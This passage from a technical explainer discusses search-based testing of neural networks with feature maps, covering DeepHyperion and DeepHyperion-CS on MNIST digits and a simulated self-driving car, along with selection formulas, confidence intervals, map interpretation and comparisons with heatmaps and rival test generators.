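How much this helps depends on how many seeds there are to choose from. For digits, the researchers kept 800 of 900 images of the digit 5 drawn from the MNIST test set, so the selection discarded only one in nine. For roads, they kept 24 of the 40 they generated in the first study and 48 of 80 in the follow-up, which gave the selection more influence. They reported similar results for other digits but did not publish the figures.

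The program has to run the system on every seed before choosing among them, because the choice depends on each seed's fitness and sometimes its behavioural features. This takes almost no computation for digits, but for roads it means 80 simulated drives before the first mutation.

### Deciding which input stays

The search minimises fitness, which is the right digit's lead in confidence over the strongest wrong answer, or the car's smallest margin to the edge of its lane. Zohdinasab and colleagues state that both functions are minimised, but they also write that a mutant replaces the occupant if it has a "higher fitness value". A tester who followed that phrase literally would fill the map with the inputs that the system handles best. The phrase comes from evolutionary computing, where the fitter individual is kept. Mouret and Clune's own algorithm does keep the higher number, because it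 searches for good robots.

The following invented run shows the whole decision. The axes are moves (the measure of discontinuity) and luminosity (the measure of boldness). Their scaling factors, 0.5 and 0.05 respectively, give a coarse grid that keeps the numbers small.

| Input | Moves | Luminosity | Cell | Fitness | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed A | 4.6 | 71 | (2, 3) | 0.50 | Starts the map |
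| Seed B | 10.8 | 33 | (5, 1) | 0.20 | Extends the map |
| Mutant of A | 4.2 | 66 | (2, 3) | 0.35 | Replaces A |
| Mutant of B | 11.3 | 29 | (5, 1) | 0.28 | Discarded |
| Mutant of A's replacement | 4.4 | 58 | (2, 2) | 0.80 | Fills an empty cell |

Seed A goes to column ⌊0.5 × 4.6⌋ = 2 and row ⌊0.05 × 71⌋ = 3. Seed B goes to column 5 and row 1, which extends the map to 12 cells.

The first mutant lands in A's cell. The classifier's confidence is lower for the mutant than for A (0.35 against 0.50), so the mutant replaces A. The second lands in B's cell, but the classifier handles it better than it handles B, so B stays. The last mutant gets a place because its cell was empty, even though it has the highest fitness of all five inputs. A later mutant may well replace it.

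### Capping the fitness of failures

In the follow-up study, Zohdinasab and colleagues treat any fitness below −0.1 as −0.1, since the input has already clearly failed. A mutant with a raw fitness of −0.6 therefore can't replace an input already at −0.1 in the same cell. The researchers want to keep a few extreme inputs from dominating the search, and they care more about finding failures in different conditions than about finding one enormous failure.

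For a digit, the cap means that the confidence in a wrong answer is 0.1 higher than in the right one. For a car, it means that the centre of mass is 10 centimetres outside the lane, assuming the simulator measures in metres.

Because fitness is capped at −0.1, a road where the car drifts 10 centimetres over the line can have the same fitness as one where it drives off into the grass. If a mutant needs strictly lower fitness to replace a cell's occupant, as the papers describe, a failing cell keeps the first input that reached −0.1, even if the search later produced a more severe failure. A reader therefore can't use these maps to rank failing cells by severity unless the tester also stored the uncapped values.

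### Favouring productive parents

Plain DeepHyperion is just as likely to pick a cell whose last fifty mutants all went in the bin as a cell whose mutants keep finding new places. DeepHyperion-CS keeps track of this with a contribution score, the "CS" in its name:

CS(*x*) = placements of *x*'s mutants ÷ times the search selected *x*

An input that the search has never selected has a score of 1. If the search selects it once and its mutant gets a place on the map, the score is 1/1 = 1.0. If the search selects it again and discards the mutant, the score drops to 1/2 = 0.5. A third selection with a successful mutant raises it to 2/3. If an input's only mutant so far has failed, its score is zero, although the paper gives a range that excludes zero.

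The score changes quickly at first and slowly later, so after 100 selections one more failure hardly moves it. Every newly placed input starts at 1, so the ranking favours new inputs and the search tends to continue from recently reached cells.

For half of its picks, on average, the program sorts the inputs by score and gives those with high scores a better chance of selection. It chooses the rest at random. An input's chance depends on its rank, so the effect of the drop from 1.0 to 0.5 depends on how many other inputs it falls behind. Zohdinasab and colleagues write that the drop halves the input's chance of selection, but this doesn't follow from their method.

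Another possible approach is to treat the choice of parent as a multi-armed bandit problem, like that of a gambler who has to find out which slot machine pays best while playing them. *Monte Carlo Elites* (Sfikas, Liapis and Yannakakis, 2021) applies this idea to MAP-Elites using variations of the upper confidence bound. These rules add a bonus to the average success of options that have had few tries. The contribution score gives such options less protection. Each input starts with an optimistic score, but if its first mutant fails, the score falls to zero and its chance of being chosen again comes mainly from the random picks.

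### A missing term in the ranking formula

DeepHyperion-CS turns the sorted list into a choice with linear ranking, a method that Darrell Whitley published in 1989. The formula in the paper can't be right as printed. With *N* inputs in the list, a bias *b* and a random number *r* between 0 and 1, it reads

index = *N* · √(*b*² − 4(*b* − 1)*r*) / (2(*b* − 1))

The researchers set *b* to 1.5, which reduces the formula to *N* · √(2.25 − 2*r*). The index is then 1.5*N* when *r* is 0 and 0.5*N* when *r* is 1. It would never fall in the first half of the list, and for any *r* below 0.625 it would be past the end.

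The correct version follows from what linear ranking is meant to do. Let *u* be a position in the list, from 0 at the front to 1 at the end. The chance of selection should fall in a straight line from *b* times the average at the front to 2 − *b* times the average at the end, so at position *u* it is *b* − 2(*b* − 1)*u*. To draw from this distribution, the program looks for the position at which the chances up to *u* add up to *r*:

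*bu* − (*b* − 1)*u*² = *r*

Solving for *u* and multiplying by *N* gives

index = *N* · (*b* − √(*b*² − 4(*b* − 1)*r*)) / (2(*b* − 1))

The printed formula lacks the "*b* −" before the root. With that term restored and *b* set to 1.5, the index runs from 0 to *N*, as it should. The corrected formula also fits the documentation of *SelectLRSelective* in xegaSelectGene (2025), another implementation of Whitley's method, where a bias of 1.0 means uniform random selection and values should preferably stay below 2. In the corrected formula, a bias of 1.0 gives the front and the end of the list equal chances of selection, and a bias above 2 would make the chance at the end negative.

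The order of the list is also a problem. The corrected formula favours inputs at the front, but the paper's program sorts them by ascending score, which would put the least productive ones there. To favour the most productive inputs, the program has to sort in descending order or count from the end.

These are probably mistakes in the write-up, since a program that pointed past the end of its list in five picks out of eight would hardly have worked. The public instructions for the digit tool, *DeepHyperion-MNIST* by the GitHub user zohdit, give only the settings that switch between the two versions, so they don't settle the sorting order. Plain DeepHyperion uses "random" with a probability of 0.0, and DeepHyperion-CS uses "ranked" with 0.5.

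If the code follows the corrected method, the search only mildly favours productive parents. Half of the picks are ranked, and in those the top input has 1.5 times the average chance of being picked and the bottom one 0.5 times. The other half are random, so the overall chances are 1.25 and 0.75 times the average, and the search picks the most productive input about 1.67 times as often as the least productive one.

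### Settings and costs

The researchers chose their settings after a few preliminary runs. The table gives those of the follow-up study.

| Setting | Digits | Roads |
|---|---|---|
| Seeds | 900 | 80 |
| Starting population | 800 | 48 |
| Mutation range | 0.01 to 0.6 | 1 to 6 |
| Probability of a ranked pick | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Ranking bias | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Budget per run | 1 hour | 10 hours of simulated time |

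The budgets differ because the digit classifier processes an image within milliseconds, while a simulated drive takes minutes. In the first study, digit runs with rotation and boldness as axes produced an average of 7,292 misread images in an hour. The driving configuration with the most failures, which used mean lateral position and turn count as axes, averaged 213 failing roads in ten hours, so an average drive must have taken less than 170 seconds. At two minutes a drive, the 80 seed roads of the follow-up study would take 2 hours and 40 minutes before the search made its first mutant.

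Digit runs don't need special equipment. zohdit tested the tool on a machine with 16 gigabytes of memory and a GeForce 940MX, a small laptop graphics chip. Road experiments take much longer. For the car, the follow-up study ran each tool 10 to 20 times on each of three pairs of axes, which came to 300 to 600 hours of simulated driving per tool. The researchers said they tested only three of the ten possible pairs because the experiments took so long.

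Testers can save time by evaluating candidates in parallel. Mouret and Clune ran their version this way, in batches on a cluster of computers, and the method would also work for simulated drives because no drive depends on another in its batch. Later driving work also replaced some simulations with a surrogate model, a predictor that needs little compute.

### What the contribution score gained

Zohdinasab and colleagues compared DeepHyperion-CS with plain DeepHyperion using the same code, so the two differed only in how they picked parents. They ran each version 30 times on each digit map. The table gives the effect size wherever DeepHyperion-CS did significantly better. Effect size depends on how often a run of one version beats a run of the other, not by how much.

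| System | Axes | Mapped misbehaviours | Filled cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | Discontinuity, boldness | More (large) | More (small) |
| Digits | Rotation, boldness | More (large) | More (large) |
| Digits | Rotation, discontinuity | More (large) | More (large) |
| Car | Lateral position, steering variation | More (medium) | No clear difference |
| Car | Lateral position, turn count | More (large) | No clear difference |
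| Car | Steering variation, curvature | No clear difference | More (medium) |

DeepHyperion-CS therefore found more mapped misbehaviours for five of the six pairs and filled more cells for four. The biggest gain was on the map of rotation and discontinuity, where it found over 120 more mapped misbehaviours and filled almost twice as many cells. On the map of discontinuity and boldness, the gain was small in practice, and the researchers describe the two versions' results as similar.

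They also plotted the number of mapped misbehaviours against time and measured the area under the curve, which is larger if a search finds more failures or finds them sooner. DeepHyperion-CS had a significantly larger area in 9 of 12 comparisons, counting mapped misbehaviours and filled cells separately. The largest difference was 65%, for mapped misbehaviours on the rotation and discontinuity map. The area depends on the total number of failures found as well as the speed, so this doesn't mean the search was 65% faster.

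On the two digit maps with a rotation axis, DeepHyperion-CS had a clear lead within three minutes on one and eight on the other. Rotation runs from about −180 to 180 in this study, and much of the gain came from large areas below −60 that DeepHyperion-CS explored and plain DeepHyperion had missed. DeepHyperion-CS found a great many failures there.

The digit results are convincing, though it is a little surprising that such a mild preference could nearly double a map's coverage. Perhaps the advantage compounds, because each new cell gives the search another place to start from.

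The driving results are weaker. The researchers ran each driving comparison at least ten times, then added runs, up to 20, until the difference became significant or they judged they had enough data to rule one out. Stopping as soon as a difference is significant raises the chance of a false positive above the usual 5%. The large effect on lateral position and turn count is less likely to result from this rule than the medium effects on the other two pairs.

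No one has reported the effect of the fitness cap. The follow-up paper doesn't compare runs with and without it, and both versions presumably used it because they shared the same code.

### Signs of a stalled or badly seeded run

The most useful way to check whether the search had time to fill the map is to plot filled cells against time, because the finished map doesn't show this. In the follow-up study, DeepHyperion-CS was still finding new digit cells at the end of the hour, although more slowly, and Zohdinasab and colleagues conclude that the search hadn't reached its limit. A tester who sees a similar curve should run the search longer before drawing conclusions from the empty cells.

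If the curve is flat, either the search has filled every cell it can reach or it is stuck. A second run from different seeds helps to tell these apart. If it fills cells that the first run left empty, inputs for those cells exist and the first run missed them. For example, plain DeepHyperion's rotation maps are empty below −60, even though inputs exist there. Someone with only those maps might have concluded that a 5 can't lean that far.

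The number of mapped misbehaviours can keep rising after the number of filled cells has levelled off, because the search is still replacing correct inputs with failing ones in cells it filled earlier. A tester who stopped the search at that point would miss these later failures.

In DeepHyperion-CS, if almost all the contribution scores are close to zero, hardly any mutants are getting into the map. The mutations may be too small to move a mutant out of its parent's cell, in which case a wider mutation range could help. But low scores are also normal late in a successful run, when most cells the search can reach hold failures at the cap and nothing can replace them.

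The easiest way to spot bad seeding is to compare the starting map with the final one. If the filled cells form small patches around the starting inputs, with wide gaps between them, the seeds were probably too few or too alike. Running the search longer may not help with digits, because the distance limit keeps every mutant close to its seed. The tester needs seeds from the missing regions, such as 5s in more slanted handwriting. Roads have no such limit, so the search can in principle reach quite different roads from any starting road, but it may need more drives than the budget allows.

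The average distance between filled cells is a less reliable measure. A run that fills only four cells, in opposite corners, scores very well on it, so the average is meaningful only alongside the number of filled cells.

Large differences between repeated runs are another warning sign. In the first study, the total number of misread digits per run had a standard deviation of only 3% of the mean on the rotation and boldness map, but 28% on the rotation and discontinuity map. DeepHyperion-CS later made its largest gain on the rotation and discontinuity map, which suggests that plain DeepHyperion reached parts of it only in some runs. For the car, the standard deviation was between 27% and 48% of the mean, depending on the axes. With that much variation, a single ten-hour run is weak evidence that a region of the road map is free of failures.

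## Reading a map and explaining failures from it

A search tests many inputs, but a map of worst examples keeps only one per cell. Some runs on digits produced thousands of misread images for a map of 625 cells. If the tester stores the result for every input, they can also use the same run to calculate how often the inputs in each cell failed.

Zohdinasab and colleagues draw a misbehaviour probability map. For each cell, they calculate the fraction of generated inputs that fail in each run, then average these fractions over all runs. Darker cells have a higher misbehaviour probability, and blank cells are feature combinations that the search never produced.

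Developers need both maps. On the map of worst examples, a cell where one input in 200 failed looks the same as a cell where all 200 failed. The probability map distinguishes these cases but doesn't show what the failures look like. It makes sense to find a dark region on the probability map first and then look at the examples stored for its cells.

### Deciding which cells to trust

A probability of 1.0 means little if the search generated only one input in the cell. Zohdinasab and colleagues therefore put a thick border around a cell only if its average probability is above 0.8 and the lower end of its Wilson confidence interval is above 0.65. The interval is a range of plausible values for the true probability, and it narrows as the number of inputs grows. If a share *p* of *n* inputs failed, its lower end is

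(*p* + *z*²/2*n* − *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

where *z* depends on the confidence level. The researchers don't state their level, so the examples here assume the usual 95%, for which *z* is 1.96.

If 9 of 10 inputs fail, the lower end is (0.9 + 0.192 − 0.267) / 1.384, or about 0.60, and the cell doesn't get a border. If 18 of 20 fail, the failure rate is the same, but the lower end rises to about 0.70 and the cell gets one.

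| Failures | Inputs | Probability | Lower end | High confidence? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 0.005 | 0.001 | No |
| 3 | 3 | 1.00 | 0.44 | No |
| 8 | 8 | 1.00 | 0.68 | Yes |
| 9 | 10 | 0.90 | 0.60 | No |
| 18 | 20 | 0.90 | 0.70 | Yes |
| 79 | 100 | 0.79 | 0.70 | No |

All six cells would show a failure on the map of worst examples. The cell with 79 failures in 100 has no border only because its failure probability is just under 0.8, so a missing border doesn't mean a cell is safe.

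The simpler textbook interval, *p* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), would work badly here because it shrinks to a single point when every input fails, so three failures out of three would count as certainty. With the Wilson interval at 95%, a cell can pass only if it has at least eight inputs, and if it has exactly eight, all of them must fail.

That requirement is hard to meet in driving tests. On the map of lateral position and steering variation, Zohdinasab and colleagues recorded an average of 183 failing roads per run in about 53 cells, or three to four failures per cell. A single ten-hour run would therefore give few cells enough inputs to pass, and a useful probability map of roads needs results from several runs.

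The researchers average each cell's share of failures across runs, so a run with one input in a cell counts as much as a run with fifty. If the only input fails in one run and 32 of 50 fail in another, the average is 0.82, which is above the threshold, even though only 33 of the 51 inputs (65%) failed. The researchers also don't explain which number of inputs they use for the interval around an average. A tester who repeats the method could instead divide the total failures by the total inputs across all runs.

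The Wilson interval also assumes that the inputs are independent. Inputs from this search aren't, since many are slightly altered copies of one another. Twenty variants of one digit are much weaker evidence than twenty digits written by different people, so the interval is too narrow.

It also helps to look at neighbouring cells, which should usually have similar probabilities if a feature is related to failure. In the DeepTheia experiments, Zohdinasab found compact dark regions on the digit maps whose axes came from the well-trained classifier or from VGG16, while the map based on the weak classifier had dark cells scattered across it. A block of dark cells may already point to a pattern worth investigating, but a single bordered cell surrounded by pale ones is a reason to run more tests.

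### What the digit maps showed

All three digit maps in the 2021 study had several regions where failure was very likely. Zohdinasab and colleagues found that the classifier tends to misclassify thin 5s that lean left or have breaks in the stroke.

The classifier also misreads some bold 5s. The stored images suggest that this happens because part of the digit closes into a circle, which makes it look like a 6 or a 9. None of the axes measures whether a stroke forms a loop, so nobody could have learned this from the cells' positions alone.

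In the follow-up study, Zohdinasab and colleagues give thick, continuous digits as an example of a region where failures are likely. This doesn't quite fit the four-by-four map at the start of the paper, where the bold digits that fail are moderately discontinuous. If most inputs in a region fail, any map of worst examples should show at least one failure there. However, the small map is an illustration and may come from a different run. The probability maps are better evidence because they draw on 30 runs for each pair of axes. Thick strokes without gaps also fit the explanation about closed loops.

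These findings cover one digit and one small classifier. Another network trained on the same images could misread different kinds of 5s.

### What the driving maps showed

The 2021 study presents probability maps for three of its five pairs of driving features. Two have a clear region of likely failure:

- With lateral position and steering variation as axes, the car tends to fail where it runs close to the edge of the lane and its steering angle varies a lot.
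- With lateral position and minimum turn radius, it tends to fail where it runs close to the edge on a road with at least one very sharp turn.

The third map uses only structural features, turn count and minimum radius, and has no high-confidence region. The researchers therefore suspect that behavioural features characterise failures better.

The region may also be missing for other reasons. The border requires a failure rate above 80%, so a group of roads on which the car fails 60% of the time wouldn't get one, even though an engineer would want to know about it. Minimum radius also puts the sharpest bends into a few cells, which mixes roads of quite different difficulty. Finally, neither feature records what comes just before the sharpest bend, and a car may be more likely to fail there if it is still recovering from the previous turn than if it enters from a straight.

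The follow-up study could have tested the second reason, because it used maximum curvature instead of minimum radius. But each of its three driving pairs includes a behavioural feature, even though the write-up lists a pairing of two structural features among the combinations it covers. So the 2021 result shows only that one pair of road measurements, on one scale, didn't isolate the failures, and the shape of a road might still predict them.

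### Which end of the lateral-position axis is the edge?

Anyone reading the driving maps has to know which way the lateral-position axis runs. Zohdinasab and colleagues define it with the edge of the lane at the high end, but their discussion puts the edge at the low end.

The lateral position metric comes from *Quality Metrics and Oracles for Autonomous Vehicles Testing* (Jahangirova, Stocco and Tonella, 2021), which also defines it as the distance from the lane's centre. This is consistent with the definition but not with the discussion.

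Judging by the numbers on the maps, the discussion is more likely to be right. In the follow-up study, the lateral-position axis runs from 145 to 199. If these are centimetres and the lane is four metres wide, the lane's edge is 200 centimetres from its centre. On those assumptions, if the axis showed distance from the centre, the car would have averaged at least 145 centimetres off-centre on every road, including the ones it drove well. If the axis shows the distance left to the edge, the car averaged between 1 and 55 centimetres off-centre, which is much more believable.

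The most likely explanation is that the program averages *w*/2 − *d*, the distance from the car's centre to the edge of the lane, and that the written definition is wrong. This is inferred from the plotted range and needs to be checked against the tool's code. Until then, it is safer to read the low end of the axis as the edge of the lane, because a reader who relied on the definition would conclude that the car fails when it drives in the middle.

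### When an axis restates the failure

If that inference is right, lateral position has a more serious problem. The axis would show the average of *w*/2 − *d* over the drive, where *d* is the car's distance from the lane's centre, and the car fails when the minimum of that same quantity is negative. Even by the written definition, the axis value and the minimum both depend entirely on *d*.

A failure can itself change a road's position on the map. Suppose the simulator records the car's position 100 times in a lane four metres wide. The car is 0.1 metres from the centre in 90 of these measurements and 2.5 metres from it in the other ten, when it runs wide at a bend. Its average distance from the centre is 0.34 metres, which leaves 166 centimetres to the edge of the lane. Without the mistake at the bend, that figure would have been 190. On an axis from 145 to 199 centimetres with 25 cells,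 the mistake moves the road by about eleven cells.

So it isn't surprising that failures gather at one end of this axis. The map describes what happened during the failed drives, but a developer can't use it to predict which roads will cause failures, because a road's position on the map partly depends on whether the car failed there.

The overlap isn't complete. A car can stay 1.5 metres off-centre in a four-metre lane for a whole drive without failing, and another can fail by briefly leaving its lane once during an almost perfect drive. But the overlap weakens the argument that behavioural features explain failures better than structural ones. Both of the 2021 maps with a clear region use lateral position, and the one without doesn't, so the result may be specific to lateral position rather than true of behavioural features in general.

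Steering variation is less circular because the failure rule doesn't involve steering. But in the follow-up study, Zohdinasab and colleagues report that roads with the same steering variation could end in failure or not, depending on the lateral position. They present this as a sign that their tools can trigger different outcomes for the same behaviour. It also suggests that steering variation alone doesn't separate failures from non-failures very well, and that lateral position accounts for much of the separation.

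Steering variation may also be a symptom of failure, since a car that has drifted out of its lane may swerve to get back. Jahangirova and colleagues note that worse driving often shows up as erratic steering. To find metrics that could serve as test oracles, meaning rules that decide whether a test has passed, they collected 126 from research on human drivers, asked 63 people to rate videos of simulated self-driving cars, and kept the 26 that best matched the ratings. Combinations of these metrics detected between 73% and 100% of deliberately damaged driving networks, with false alarms in at most 7% of cases. Because these metrics track bad driving so closely, they are useful for judging a drive but poor candidates for explaining why it went wrong.

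Behavioural maps can still separate a car that slowly drifts wide from one that swings from side to side, and these problems may need different repairs. They can also measure how varied a set of failures is. Biagiola, Klikovits and colleagues did this for a contest between driving-test generators, using steering variation and mean lateral position together with direction coverage and maximum curvature (*SBFT Tool Competition 2023 Cyber Physical Systems Track*, 2023). Circularity matters less there because the organisers wanted to compare failures, not predict them.

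A developer who wants a behavioural feature that predicts failure could measure it only on the part of the drive before the car gets into difficulty. If cars that steered erratically on the first half of a road tended to fail on the second half, erratic steering would be a real warning sign.

### Why a cell's probability isn't a failure rate

The probabilities on these maps come from a search designed to cause failures. Once it finds one, it can produce many similar failures, and a lot of them will fall in the same cell and have the same cause.

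Suppose the search generates ten digits in a cell and the classifier reads them all correctly. It misreads the eleventh, which becomes the cell's stored input. Over the rest of the run, 100 variants of that digit land in the cell, and the classifier misreads 90 of them. The cell now has 91 failures in 111 inputs. Its failure probability is 0.82 and the lower end of the confidence interval is 0.74, so it gets a thick border. But all 91 failures are one unusual image and its variants, and the only evidence from other digits is the first ten, which the classifier read correctly.

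The real failure rate can be far lower than the rate on a map. Whole regions of the probability maps have a failure rate above 80%, but when the researchers trained the same kind of classifier again for a later study, it misread only 11 of the roughly 900 5s in the standard test set, or about 1%. The people who wrote the test digits may rarely write 5s like the ones in these regions, or the search may have filled the regions with variants of a few hard cases. Readers can't tell from the map which explanation is right.

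Likewise, a dark cell in a map of roads means that the search's changes to roads of that kind often made the car fail in the simulator. To estimate how often the car would fail on real roads of that kind, a tester would need a representative sample of them. To estimate the car's overall failure rate, the tester would also need to know how common each kind of road is.

However, the pattern of dark cells doesn't depend entirely on how the search picks parents. DeepHyperion and DeepHyperion-CS pick them differently, but their driving maps show almost the same pattern. On the digit map of discontinuity and boldness, DeepHyperion-CS has only slightly more dark cells and two more cells with thick borders. This similarity is somewhat reassuring, but both tools mutate inputs in the same way and keep the worst input in each cell.

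### From a shared cell to a cause

A dark region in a probability map shows that inputs with certain properties often fail, but those properties may only be correlated with the real cause. Zohdinasab and colleagues therefore go further than the maps can support when they describe them as a form of root-cause analysis.

In bold 5s, for example, the thick strokes are more likely to touch, which can close a loop. The classifier might have no trouble with thick strokes themselves and misread bold 5s only when they contain a loop. A developer who added bold 5s with open curves to the training data might then see no improvement.

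A tester could check this with the input model by moving the control points of the failing bold digits so that the loop opens while the stroke stays thick. If the classifier then reads them correctly, the loop was probably the problem. The tester could also thin the strokes and leave the loop closed. If the digits still fail, boldness matters less than it appears to from the map. The DeepHyperion papers don't report an experiment like this, so their explanations of the dark regions are reasonable but unconfirmed.

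### Comparing feature maps with heatmaps

Another way to explain a failure is to find the part of the individual input that misled the network. Heatmap methods do this by colouring the pixels or words that contributed most to its answer. *An Empirical Study on Low- and High-Level Explanations of Deep Learning Misbehaviours* (Zohdinasab, Riccio and Tonella, 2023) compared feature maps with two such methods, Integrated Gradients and LIME.

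Integrated Gradients starts from a blank input, such as a black image, and turns it gradually into the real one. Along the way, it adds up how strongly each pixel affects the network's output:

IG*ᵢ* = (*xᵢ* − *x*′*ᵢ*) · ∫₀¹ ∂*F*(*x*′ + *a*(*x* − *x*′))/∂*xᵢ* d*a*

Here *x* is the real image, *x*′ is the blank one and *F* is the output to be explained. The researchers approximated the integral in 50 steps.

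LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) works without access to the network's internals. It alters regions of an image or words of a text, records how the network's output changes, and fits a simple linear model to the results. The study used 100 altered versions for each image and 5,000 for each text.

If the blank image in Integrated Gradients is black, every black pixel of the real image has *xᵢ* − *x*′*ᵢ* = 0 and gets a score of zero. The heatmap therefore can't highlight a gap in a stroke. A feature map can have an axis for gaps, but it doesn't show where in the image the problem lies.

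The study covered two classification tasks. The first was digit recognition, using 250 images of the digit 5 that were misclassified. Of these, 11 were real handwriting from the test set, and two test generators, DeepJanus and Sinvad, produced the other 239. The second task was to classify film reviews as positive or negative, using 250 positive reviews that an 88%-accurate classifier had labelled negative. The features for reviews were the numbers of positive words, negative words and verbs, with the number of verbs serving as a proxy for text complexity.

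#### Do the methods group failures in the same way?

The researchers could not compare a map cell directly with a heatmap, so they compared how each technique groups the same failures. On a feature map, the failures in one cell form a group. For the heatmap methods, a clustering algorithm grouped inputs with similar heatmaps.

The experiments covered 13 configurations for each task. Seven were feature maps with five cells per axis, one for each combination of one, two or three features. The other six were three versions of each of the two heatmap methods, one with full heatmaps and two with heatmaps compressed to two numbers.

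To score the similarity, the researchers took each group made by one technique and checked how its members were spread across the other technique's groups. They measured this spread with the impurity formula used for DeepTheia's maps, 1 − (*p*₁² + *p*₂² + …), where each *p* is the share of members in one of the other technique's groups. For example, if a group contains three digits with similar heatmaps, and two share a map cell while the third is in another, its impurity is 1 − (4/9 + 1/9) = 4/9. The similarity is one minus the average impurity of all groups. The result depends on which technique comes first, so the researchers calculated it both ways and kept the higher value.

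Similarity with feature maps averaged 0.65 for Integrated Gradients and 0.64 for LIME. Zohdinasab and colleagues consider this low. They compare it to a group of 100 inputs, 23 of which the other technique would place elsewhere.

It is hard to know how low these values are without a comparison with random groupings. The highest similarity, 0.94, was between a map with rotation as its only axis and the full heatmaps from Integrated Gradients. The map had five groups, while the heatmaps had 44, with fewer than six digits each on average. Small groups can easily fit inside large ones by chance, especially if most of the digits have a similar tilt. The scores support the conclusion that the techniques often group failures differently, but they do not show precisely how much the groupings differ.

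#### Do people find the explanations useful?

The researchers then asked software engineering researchers to judge the explanations. They received 48 completed questionnaires, 29 about digits and 19 about reviews, each with ten questions, for a total of 480 answers. Each question showed one misclassified input with three explanations, and respondents could choose as many as made sense to them, or none.

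| Choice | Digits (290 answers) | Film reviews (190 answers) |
|---|---|---|
| Feature values | 71 (24%) | 74 (39%) |
| Integrated Gradients | 87 (30%) | 125 (66%) |
| LIME | 64 (22%) | 60 (32%) |
| None of them | 108 (37%) | 25 (13%) |

People rejected all three explanations in 133 of the 480 answers (28%), and did so almost three times as often for digits as for reviews. Words may be easier to interpret than pixels. If a heatmap highlights "stupid" in a positive review, most people will see at once why a classifier might call the review negative, but a few coloured pixels in a 5 require more guesswork.

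Zohdinasab and colleagues conclude that feature maps and heatmaps are complementary, mainly because people often chose one and not the other. For digits, people chose only the feature values in 36 answers, only Integrated Gradients in 58 and only LIME in 45. The preferred method also changed from image to image. For one image of a 5, most people (23 of 29) chose Integrated Gradients and five chose the feature values, probably because the heatmap highlighted the pixels that made the top of the digit look like a 9. For another, 12 chose the feature values and two chose Integrated Gradients.

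But people chose the two heatmap methods, Integrated Gradients and LIME, together even less often. The published totals imply that they did so only eight times, while they chose feature values with Integrated Gradients 24 times and with LIME 14 times. So the low overlap isn't specific to the difference between features and pixels. Many people may just have picked the one explanation they liked best. For the reviews, they mostly chose feature values and a heatmap together, which is better evidence that one can add to the other.

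The survey also didn't fully test feature maps, because people saw the feature values of a single input, not a map with its neighbouring cells and dark regions. A luminosity value for one digit isn't very informative unless the reader knows that most digits with similar values fail. People judged whether an explanation was plausible, which doesn't show that it was correct. A heatmap that highlights "stupid" is convincing even if the classifier would have given the same answer without that word.

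A developer could use a map to find a group of failures and then compare the heatmaps of several inputs in the group. If the heatmaps all highlight the same part of the digit, the developer has a specific hypothesis to test by changing that part.

Heatmaps can also help find failures. *XMutant* (Chen, Biagiola and colleagues, 2025) uses them to decide which part of an input to change, whereas earlier generators made random changes. In tests on digits, text and driver assistance, this produced up to 125% more failures than an existing method.

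## What the maps found that other testing missed

Feature maps take more preparation than an ordinary search for failures, so they are only worth making if they reveal something that search misses. In both DeepHyperion studies, Zohdinasab and colleagues compared their tool, which uses illumination search, with earlier test generators on the same time budget. On digits, their tool found failures in far more cells than any earlier generator. For the car, its lead in failing cells disappeared on two of three maps once the researchers counted every road that the strongest earlier generator had produced, but it still filled more of each map.

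Neither study included random testing, the cheapest alternative. Experiments on other systems suggest that it is harder to beat than it sounds.

### The rival tools

DeepJanus searches for the boundary between correct behaviour and failure. It returns pairs of very similar inputs, such as two roads that differ by one slightly sharper bend, where the car stays in its lane on one and leaves it on the other. The search favours inputs that are close to the boundary and different from those already found. Vincenzo Riccio and Paolo Tonella built DeepJanus before they worked on DeepHyperion, and both tools use the same input models for digits and roads. Differences between the tools' results should therefore come from the search, not from the kinds of input each can make.

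DLFuzz changes the pixels of an existing image and uses neuron coverage to guide the changes. It could alter a single camera frame but not the shape of a road, so the researchers ran it only on the digit classifier.

AsFault generates roads with a single-objective genetic algorithm, which makes it the closest of the three to pure worst-case search. The researchers added it in the follow-up study, for the car only.

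### Counting cells and measuring their spread

The studies count mapped misbehaviours (cells with at least one failure) and filled cells (cells with any input at all). Neither count shows whether the cells are spread over the map or bunched together, so the researchers also calculated sparseness. For each failing cell, they measured the distance to the failing cell farthest from it, then took the average:

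sparseness = (1/*n*) · Σ*ᵢ* max*ⱼ* dist(*i*, *j*)

Here *n* is the number of failing cells and dist is the number of steps between two cells along rows and columns. The same formula applied to filled cells gives the sparseness of coverage.

A tool can get the highest possible score on this measure by finding only two failures. On a 25 by 25 grid, failures in opposite corners are 24 columns and 24 rows apart, which gives a score of 48. A tool that found a failure in every cell would score only 36.48, because the average distance from a cell to the farther end of each axis is 18.24 steps.

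The follow-up study added a second version, which averages the distances between all pairs of failing cells. This makes the problem worse, because the two corner cells still score 48 but the full map drops to 16.7.

On two of the three driving maps in the follow-up study, the few failures that DeepJanus found were significantly sparser than those of DeepHyperion-CS. AsFault, which filled few cells, also had sparser coverage than DeepHyperion-CS. Zohdinasab and colleagues correctly explain that a few distant cells inflate the sparseness measure. In the first study, however, they had presented their own tool's higher sparseness as evidence that it found more diverse failures.

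That evidence still has some value. On digits, DeepHyperion had both more failing cells and higher sparseness than its rivals, so a shortage of failing cells can't explain its sparseness score.

### The first comparison

In the first study, Zohdinasab and colleagues ran each tool 30 times on the digit classifier and 10 times on the car.

DeepHyperion found significantly more mapped misbehaviours than the other tools on every map. On digits, it averaged more than 100 for each pair of axes. On the map of rotation and boldness, it found over 250 more than the next-best tool and also filled over 250 more cells.

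For the car, DeepHyperion's largest lead over DeepJanus in failing cells was on the map of lateral position and steering variation. It averaged 53.4 failing cells there, 48.3 more than DeepJanus. DeepHyperion filled 111.8 cells on this map, and on each of the five driving maps it filled at least 47.7 more cells than DeepJanus.

The researchers also compared the total number of failures per run, regardless of where they fell on the map.

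| System | DeepHyperion, depending on the axes | DeepJanus | DLFuzz |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 1,163 to 7,292 | 43 | 111 |
| Car | 140 to 213 | 5.2 | not applicable |

These totals aren't directly comparable. DeepHyperion's totals include inputs that the search generated and then discarded, since its map keeps only one per cell. The DeepJanus figure appears to cover only the roads it returned at the end. DeepJanus is designed to return a small set of boundary pairs, so 5.2 is a poor measure of how many failing roads it produced in ten hours.

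The roads that DeepJanus did return were hardly repetitive. Its 5.2 failures occupied about five cells, almost one each. That might have satisfied a developer who wanted a handful of different failures, but the developer would have learned much less about the rest of the map.

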